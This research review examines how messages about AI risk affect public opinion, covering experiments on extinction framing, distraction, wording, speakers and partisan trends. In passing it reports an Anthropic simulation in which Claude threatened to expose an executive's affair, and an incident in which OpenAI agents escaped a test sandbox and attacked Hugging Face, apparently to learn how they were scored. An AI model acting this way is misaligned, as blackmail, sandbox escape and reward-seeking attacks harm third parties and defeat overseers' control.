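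But the same mistake would make people underestimate how soon AI will take their jobs, so it can't explain why messages about jobs did so much better than messages about extinction. Correcting the mistake may not achieve much either. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but didn't meaningfully change support for retraining workers or a universal basic income.

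Menon and Zhang tested forecasts about work, so a forecast about extinction might have had more effect. Their result is still a problem for both sides of the debate. It doesn't support the idea that people will demand action once they understand how fast AI is moving, and it suggests that job loss, the highest-ranked theme in the Seismic test, doesn't easily change views on policy.

The claim about personal connection relies on the self-reference effect, in which people remember a word better after considering whether it describes them than after considering, say, what it means. The effect is well established, but it concerns memory, and a voter can remember a leaflet without acting on it. The Seismic results don't fit the claim closely either. Messages about children ranked second among people without children, and people aged 65 and over with grown-up children were the most enthusiastic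 about both the jobs and the children messages, though many people in this age group have retired.

Extinction is also a personal harm, because it would kill the reader. If an extinction message seems to be about nobody in particular, the wording may be at fault. A sentence about the reader's own children not growing up is more personal than one about "humanity". The self-reference effect is therefore a reason to reword extinction messages, but only a weak reason to drop them.

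### How people judge human extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied what roughly 2,500 people in the United States and Britain think about extinction when they do consider it. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

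Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction would be a much greater loss than the step before it, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Most people think extinction would be very bad and that humanity should prevent it, but in the basic version of the survey question, only 23% of the Americans surveyed thought losing the last 20% of people was worse than losing the first 80%.

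Small changes to the story changed people's answers substantially. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, 47% thought the final step was worse. When participants were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future, 77% thought so. People seem to focus on living victims unless they are prompted to think about the future.

Campaigners on AI risk therefore can't assume that "everyone will die" will sound much worse to people than "billions will die". They could try describing the future that extinction would prevent. But participants in the experiment had to accept that future as part of the story, whereas readers of a leaflet may doubt that the future will be good, or that AI threatens it.

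How likely people think extinction is may matter more than how bad they think it would be. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues ran five studies in the United States and China for *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. Participants wanted much more spent on prevention but saw it as one important issue among several, and reasoned arguments did little to change that view.

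Convincing people that extinction is likely might not be enough to make AI a priority for them. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

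These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause extinction and ranked it as a top issue. Roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. Both percentages are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no connection with treating AI as a leading issue.

A voter can care about AI and still rank prices and health care above it, so "don't care" is too strong. Some of the 27% may have had a distant date in mind, and others may never have considered the question before. Some may think the government can't do anything about it. Each explanation calls for a different message, and the poll can't distinguish between them. Trippenbach and colleagues would say that these voters are avoiding an unbearable thought, which is also possible, though voters who tell a pollster that extinction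 is likely haven't avoided it altogether.

### The distraction hypothesis

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* raised a different objection to extinction warnings, comparing them to a magician's sleight of hand that hides the real issues. It argued that portraying AI as all-powerful helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that such warnings reduce concern about present harms.

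The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks a technology that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside must be extremely sure it is tiny. He also asks why people can't care about both extinction and everyday harms, though he admits that time and money are limited.

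Price's argument addresses whether extinction deserves attention, but it doesn't settle whether talking about extinction draws attention away from other issues. A risk could deserve attention and still have that effect, so the question has to be tested with experiments.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice. To make the test headlines, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening text in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits would differ in content but not in tone.

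Participants then rated statements about AI's possible effects. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a harm or be able to cause it, "likelihood" meant the chance that the harm would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant the harm would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi separated likelihood from impact in Study 2 because they realized the capability question might mix the two.

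The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. The *P*-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted value accounts for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested across the three studies.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | *P* | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
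| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
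| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the other seven effects are positive, whereas all seven should have been negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps people who read that AI is dangerous in one way conclude that it is dangerous in general.

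The exception is the impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi treat it as a trend because its adjusted *P*-value is 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05, though 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049. Chance is still a plausible explanation. Study 2 tested 27 hypotheses. If no headline had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one unadjusted *P*-value would fall below 0.005 about one time in eight.

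Study 3 is the best check on that result, and it found no such drop. But Study 2 included Britons and asked each person to rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas Study 3 included only Americans and asked them to rate every statement. People who see all the harms side by side may find it easier to keep the immediate ones in mind.

Finding "no consistent evidence" of distraction does not rule it out, but Study 3 limits how large the effect could be. The published figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.2 to 0.4 points for the impact of immediate risks, −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood, and −0.1 to 0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale. Reading five headlines about extinction could therefore have lowered concern slightly, but a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is hard to reconcile with these results.

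The experiments provide little evidence about the kind of distraction that worried the editors of *Nature*. A participant can raise the rating for extinction without lowering the rating for bias, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a legislative committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on hiring software. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also different from following years of news coverage. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes's cautious statement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

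Events in the autumn of 2023 show why it is hard to tell whether extinction warnings distract governments from everyday harms. After months of such warnings, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as catastrophic risks. A few days later, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park that focused on the most serious risks from the most advanced systems. The order is evidence against the distraction hypothesis and the summit is evidence for it, but nobody knows what either would have looked like without the warnings.

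### Why the two studies are compatible

The Seismic team measured which messages people preferred, while Hoes and Gilardi measured whether messages changed beliefs. The message people like least can be the one that changes their beliefs most, as in the invented comparison of a jobs message with an extinction message. So the two results need not conflict, even though extinction messages seem to fail in the Seismic test and work in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

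The studies agree that people start out more doubtful about existential risks from AI than about immediate ones. In Study 3, participants rated AI as both less capable of causing existential risks and less likely to cause them. Those doubts could explain why extinction messages ranked last and also why they had room to change beliefs.

One result from Study 3 also resembles Schubert, Caviola and Faber's finding. Participants thought that existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate ones if they occurred, even though existential risks include human extinction and immediate ones include biased software. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. But we would also expect these answers from people who don't think of extinction as uniquely bad.

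Neither study shows which kind of message a campaign should use to pass a law. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in Study 2, as well as support for a petition on responsible AI development and willingness to sign it, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. Their finding that extinction headlines change beliefs about extinction helps a campaign only if those beliefs affect what people support or do, and Jain's poll is a reason to doubt that they automatically do.

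### From concern to policy

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend messages about jobs and children partly because they rank well, and partly because they hope that concern about everyday harms will raise AI's salience (how important people consider it relative to other issues) and lead politicians to pass laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. In their example, public anger about a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot could lead to mandatory safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could later use those powers on a system that might escape human control.

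They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda, but they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction. The main danger they name is that legislators might answer the anger with parental controls or a ban on chatbots for children, and the public might then lose interest. Companies could also portray the campaign as a moral panic.

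That danger probably depends on which everyday harm the campaign chooses. A law that makes companies test chatbots for harm to children sets up inspections and reporting rules that could apply to other AI risks. The natural remedies for job loss are retraining and income support, and neither makes an AI system safer. The children theme may therefore suit this strategy better, even though jobs scored higher.

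The team also argues that extinction warnings have failed to build a movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, and the Bletchley Park summit hardly affected search volume. Searches rose again in August 2025, but only alongside a much larger rise in searches about AI and suicide, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The team accepts that search volume is a crude measure, because it follows the news and doesn't show whether anyone joined or signed anything. The data also end in September 2025, a year before Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post.

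An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to messages about extinction, messages about everyday harms, or no message, and measuring their support for a law or some real action. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have done this. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares covered a talk about extinction, with no message about everyday harms for comparison. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that includes both kinds of harm, so it doesn't compare them.

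Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on AI and automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI hasn't become a polarizing issue. They found that people knew little about the subject and that pessimism about its effect on work was widespread. The researchers recorded signatures on Change.org petitions as well as opinions, which may be the most useful part of the design for AI risk campaigners.

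An experiment of that size, with 11,418 people split equally into three groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in petition signing rates between the extinction group and the everyday group. This assumes that about 10% of people would sign without seeing any message. Researchers should write at least ten messages of each kind and end all of them with the same request.

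They should also offer two petitions, which could be one for safety tests on all advanced AI systems and one for a narrow remedy such as age limits on chatbots. If messages about everyday harms won more signatures for both, Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy would look much stronger. If they won more only for the age limits, a campaign that cares mainly about extinction would have to decide whether a larger movement was worth getting a law less useful to its goal.

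## Wording, speakers and real incidents

Messages that warn about the same AI harm can differ in their wording, whom they quote and whether they describe a real incident. A leaflet might say that an AI system "wanted" to escape or describe a software failure. It might quote a famous scientist or nobody, and describe what could happen in 2040 or what happened last month. Researchers have carefully tested differences in wording but have hardly tested the use of real incidents, which may matter more.

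### Describing AI as if it were human

Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or traits to something that isn't human, as in "the model thinks" or "the chatbot wants to help". Critics say it misleads the public. The word "hallucination", for example, may suggest that a chatbot perceives things when it has only produced a false sentence. People who believe AI thinks might overestimate it, fear it more, or blame it for mistakes made by the company that built it. But a campaigner could worry that a warning without such language sounds dull.

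Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science and analyzed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about the language models behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix.

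Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each set of articles and randomly assigned people to one. The first version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". In the second version, the researchers also replaced verbs that suggest a person, such as "craft", with verbs such as "produce", and described AI as a tool that people use, so that "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content".

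They then compared 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, expectations that AI will replace doctors and teachers, and views on who is responsible when AI causes harm. For each outcome they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of "no effect" means the data were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. Bayes factors let researchers distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Hou and colleagues treated anything below 3 as inconclusive.

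With both topics combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive on the other, a question about whether AI will soon teach children as well as humans do. Human-sounding language changed average fear of losing control by only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected to find. Hou and colleagues expected effects of around half a point on the five-point scales. When they analyzed the two topics separately, 17 of 26 comparisons favored no effect, but that number fell to 5 when the researchers assumed effects half as large. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show how reading such language every day for years affects people.

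For campaigners, a more important limit is that the articles were neutral explanations of technology, so nobody compared two versions of a warning. "The AI tried to stop its operators from switching it off" may well affect readers differently from "the software's output interfered with the shutdown command". The two sentences also imply different degrees of intention, and people who warn about AI disagree about, among other things, how much intention to attribute to it.

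### The "Doomsday" articles

In the same study, a fifth group (97 people) read articles about AI's dangers: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views, and they analyzed only how views changed between the start and end of the session. People's rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points (Bayes factor for a change about 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor about 37). Fear of losing control showed no clear change, which is surprising because the group had just read several pages about AI systems seeking power.

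Agreement fell in all five groups after reading, most likely because the later statements were harder to agree with. Before reading, people rated statements such as "Humans may become overly reliant on AI systems for important decisions." Afterward, they rated more extreme ones, including the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Comparing the Doomsday group with the other four avoids this problem, since all five groups answered the same questions.

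| Outcome (five-point scale) | Average change, four neutral groups | Change, Doomsday group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | +0.19 | −0.32 | −0.51 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.54 | −0.14 | +0.40 |

In this comparison, the Doomsday articles made people more afraid of losing control, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from the people who read about recommendation systems, since they had just spent half an hour reading about film suggestions and online shopping. The Doomsday group's fear was only about 0.2 points higher than that of people who read about language models.

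The articles didn't increase alarm about every effect of AI. Expectations that it would replace human workers stayed the same, with a Bayes factor of 7 in favor of no change. Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that the Doomsday group began to describe chatbots in more human terms, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

They conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The results fit that conclusion but don't show which part of the substance worked. The Doomsday articles named different harms from the neutral ones, quoted a famous scientist and described a model attempting blackmail, and any of these could have changed people's minds.

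### Telling people what AI is

Hou and colleagues changed verbs that many readers would never notice. A writer can also tell people directly what AI is and isn't, as *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends. This brief from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, covers four kinds of message.

| Kind of message | What the institute recommends |
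|---|---|
| Explanations | AI is a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. It isn't conscious, and people are involved at every stage. |
| Metaphors | AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases of society. |
| Issues | AI is a matter of social power and justice, shown through cases such as police software trained on biased arrest records. |
| Values | Everyone should be treated justly, so AI should serve the public good. |

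The FrameWorks Institute published the brief in March 2026, but most of the research is much older. According to its methods supplement, the three survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, ran from July 2022 to March 2023. Focus groups with 36 people followed in August 2023. The institute also interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. The experiments began before the release of ChatGPT and ended two months before the *Statement on AI Risk*. People who have since used chatbots at work for years may need a different explanation.

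The effects were modest. Explaining how people select the data for AI systems and design and test them reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6%, compared with no message. The "amplify" metaphor reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4%. The "echo" metaphor raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 1.75%, which could be due to chance. When the message added that powerful people control the technology, the increase was 6.5%.

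The institute compared each message with no message, not with the other version, so its results aren't enough to conclude that talk of power makes the metaphor work. In the last survey it tested 14 messages on 3,379 people, or about 225 per group if the groups were equal. An experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only effects larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. With so many comparisons, some apparent winners will be due to chance. People had also just read that biased AI causes harm, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect).

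The bigger problem for people who warn about loss of control is that the institute wants the public to focus on bias and discrimination, and treats the fear of an AI takeover as a misconception. In its focus groups, people who had worried about a takeover seemed reassured when they heard that AI isn't conscious. A campaign about existential risk that used the same explanation could weaken its own case.

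The reassurance also rests on a weak argument, because an AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to copy itself or resist a shutdown, just as a computer virus can spread without being conscious. A campaign could agree that AI isn't conscious and then explain why that doesn't make it safe, but nobody appears to have tested that message against the institute's version.

### Stressing benefits or dangers

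Whether people read good or bad news about AI makes a much larger difference. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, one group read a mock news article saying AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another read one saying AI would make them worse. Each article was roughly 400 words long. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about dangers made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative, and the article about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. Reading about dangers also increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while reading about benefits didn't clearly change it.

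These effects may be slightly biased, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this rule removed no one from it. It ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If impatient people have different views on AI, the groups were no longer alike on average.

The articles' length may help explain why they had more effect than an earlier one-sentence warning. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues found that 58% of people who read no argument supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

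*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes a similar experiment on a narrower subject, with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could reduce the energy used by buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a similar scale.

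The text about benefits raised the environmental rating by 20.5 points, and the text about harms lowered it by 29.4. Support for regulation changed much less, rising by 5.4 points after the text about harms and falling by 4.2 after the text about benefits. The abstract reports both changes in support as findings, but the fall isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The rise is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction, and would have narrowly missed the 5% level in a two-sided test. The one-sided test is legitimate because Brodeur and colleagues had registered their prediction in advance.

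The two experiments used different scales, so the table shows each effect as a share of its scale's full range.

| Effect compared with the control group | Articles on AI in general | Texts on AI and the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers: more negative belief about AI's effects | 13% | 15% |
| Dangers: more support for regulation | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Benefits: more positive belief about AI's effects | 7% | 10% |
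| Benefits: less support for regulation | No clear effect | 2.1% (not significant) |

In both experiments, reading about dangers changed people's beliefs roughly four or five times as much as their support for regulation. Many people may have wanted regulation already, since the control group in the environmental experiment averaged 42 on the scale from −100 to 100. Others may have concluded that AI is harmful without believing that the government would fix it. A campaign that tests its messages by asking how worried people are could therefore overestimate how much support they will win for a law.

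Messages may affect policy views more when the policy closely matches their subject. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. Reading about AI's benefits for buildings raised support for these subsidies by 15.4 points, almost three times the largest average change in support for regulation. Reading about AI's electricity use reduced support for the subsidies by 6.3 points, but only when the researchers adjusted for people's other characteristics. A warning about AI systems breaking into computers might likewise raise support for a law on reporting security incidents more than it raises support for "AI regulation" in general.

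Still, reading about one harm can change people's beliefs about others. People who read about electricity use also rated AI's effect on humanity 10.5 points lower, although the text mentioned no threat to humanity except climate change. This resembles Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read about existential risk also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

### Who gives the warning

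Most people can't check a claim about AI themselves, so they may judge the speaker instead. Source credibility is how believable a speaker seems, and researchers usually divide it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise means the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness means the speaker is willing to tell it. A chemist paid by a tobacco company may have plenty of expertise but little trustworthiness, and a kind neighbor who has never used a computer has the opposite problem when she talks about AI.

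The *Statement on AI Risk* relied on its signatories, who included leading scientists and executives with money to lose if people feared their products. The advocacy group ControlAI also uses expert statements with lawmakers. But it is hard to tell from these examples whether the names add anything to the message.

Brodeur and colleagues tested whether the source matters by attributing half of their texts to a scientist or scientific study and half to a news article, and found little difference. Reading about AI's electricity use lowered the environmental rating by 28.4 points when the information came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The text about benefits raised the rating by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, a preference for refrigerators that use AI, and with so many outcomes tested, one such result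 is easy to get by chance.

The results for regulation are less precise. The warning raised support for it by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and, judging from the average for both sources, by only about 3 points when it came from the news. That gap could easily be chance, but scientists could also have a real advantage of several points.

The experiment was also a mild test of credibility. Only a few words changed, such as "scientific study" and "news article", and the news articles were reporting scientists' work, so readers had little reason to trust one source much less than the other. The speaker may still matter when the choice is between, say, an independent scientist and the head of an AI company.

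*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with a wider range of speakers. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each viewed a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo for 40 seconds. The post came from scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system, and described either a visible or an invisible risk, making 12 versions. Participants rated the post's credibility, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science.

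Zhang published the data in June 2026, but no paper with the results seems to have appeared. The results may not settle much, because each of the six sources had only about 106 participants. That is enough to reliably detect a difference between two sources of about 0.4 standard deviations, but the study would probably miss a smaller, still useful advantage for scientists over companies.

The public may trust AI scientists less than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* describes research comparing public views of the two groups. A campaign may not need to avoid AI scientists as speakers, though, because people can distrust a group without rejecting its warnings. Someone who distrusts AI researchers because they build risky technology might take a call to stop more seriously when it comes from one of them.

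A company executive who says that his own product might kill people seems to be speaking against his interests, which should make him more believable. But *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that calling a product all-powerful is good advertising. Whether the warning works may depend on whether listeners think he is being candid or promoting the product.

### The Hugging Face incident as a message

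Engagious tested company leaders' warnings on July 28 and 29, 2026, using dials and focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

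For a second round on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

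Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives. People began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm hadn't planned to use a real incident. It had expected that starting with everyday concerns, such as jobs and harm to children, would make people willing to believe in larger dangers, but found in the first round that this wasn't enough.

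This explanation fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, in which giving more evidence was one of the few message choices that reliably helped. An incident is a kind of evidence that people can understand without technical training or faith in an expert. It could also provide the vivid example that extinction warnings have lacked.

But the two rounds can't show that the incident caused the change. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, so the August groups may have already been more receptive, or two more weeks of AI news may have influenced them. The published summary also omits the dial scores and the number of participants, so readers can't check the "sizable persuasive effect" it reports.

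The scripts differed in several ways, too.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Complaint about everyday AI | It makes people dumber | It is dehumanizing |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly addressed | Openly acknowledged |

Participants in July had rejected the claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it didn't think it had made them dumber. Removing that weak argument could have made the rest of the script more believable. Admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood could have helped too, because a speaker who raises the audience's main objection first may seem more honest. That admission may also explain why people brought up so many films.

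Even if the account of the Hugging Face incident caused the whole difference in results, the tests don't show that company leaders are unpersuasive speakers. Engagious removed the executives when it added the incident, so it never tested the two together. An executive's warning might be more convincing after people have heard what his company's agents did.

An experiment could separate these explanations with four otherwise identical scripts, one with the leaders' warnings, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. If about half of people find catastrophic risk plausible, around 3,100 participants would be enough to reliably detect a 5-point effect of the incident. Testing whether the leaders' warnings move liberals 5 points more than conservatives would take about 12,500 participants.

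They should also ask about policy, because participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In both rounds, conservatives were more open to specific measures like these than to "more regulation". Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

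Engagious also tested a script that praised AI's benefits, and participants doubted its claims about health, food and the economy. This result is encouraging for safety campaigners, but the script contained many weak arguments. An industry campaign with a large budget would test its arguments and keep the best ones. Favorable texts did make people more optimistic about AI in the experiments on benefits and dangers.

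Campaigners who use an incident also have to connect it to the harm they are warning about. A poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 73% of Americans, including majorities in every partisan group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, so at least 40% saw a high risk of hacking but not of extinction.

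Those people may hear about Hugging Face and conclude that companies need better computer security. To raise a larger worry, a campaigner would have to explain that the agents did something nobody had asked them to do, and why more capable systems might do the same where the damage is harder to undo. The first point is documented but the second is still a prediction, and campaigners should make that clear in their leaflets.

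## How members of the public differ

Engagious tested the same script on separate groups of conservatives and liberals to compare their reactions. Most evidence on audiences comes from polls, which measure how worried each group already is. Few researchers have tested whose views a message would change.

### Why AI hadn't polarized voters in 2024

The largest test is the petition experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why parties in these countries had hardly campaigned on AI. In October and early November 2024, they showed random groups a statement by a fictional politician. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic version warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced version combined the two.

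In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

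The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to an AI warning, raised demand for intervention without clearly changing people's willingness to sign. The claim in the paper's title that politicizing AI reduces mobilization therefore holds only for the other two statements. When 2,991 people took a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views.

The statements' effects depended on what people already believed about AI. The pessimistic statement prompted people to mention job losses mainly if they had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties gain little from an issue on which speeches pull voters toward the middle, especially while nobody knows who will gain or lose from the technology.

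In one experiment, responses did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. This is some of the best evidence that one message can work across the political spectrum, but it rules out only large differences. The standard error of the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention was about 1.2 points. If there were equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing participants, the experiment would have missed a 5-point difference in this effect between the two groups about half the time.

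The fictional politician also had no party, so participants could not move toward the party they already supported, as the Swiss voters in Bechtel's experiment did. The experiment with the fictional politician shows how people respond to arguments about AI before the parties take sides, but it may not show how they respond afterward.

### The parties since 2024

American opinion has since begun to divide by party. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

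| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties changed little. The share of liberals worried about extinction also rose, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

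A survey from only a year ago can therefore mislead. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, a June 2026 University of Wisconsin report by Eom, Mackey and colleagues, describes AI as relatively nonpartisan. Asked how risky AI is for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two options out of five. But the 2,519 participants answered in October 2025, when Pew's figures for the two parties were also about level.

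Polls from autumn 2026 show wider gaps. In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

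The partisan gap on the speed of development may not have grown as quickly as these polls suggest. YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 9 points in May, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying "too fast". Pew's trend is more reliable evidence than this comparison between pollsters because Pew asks the same question each time.

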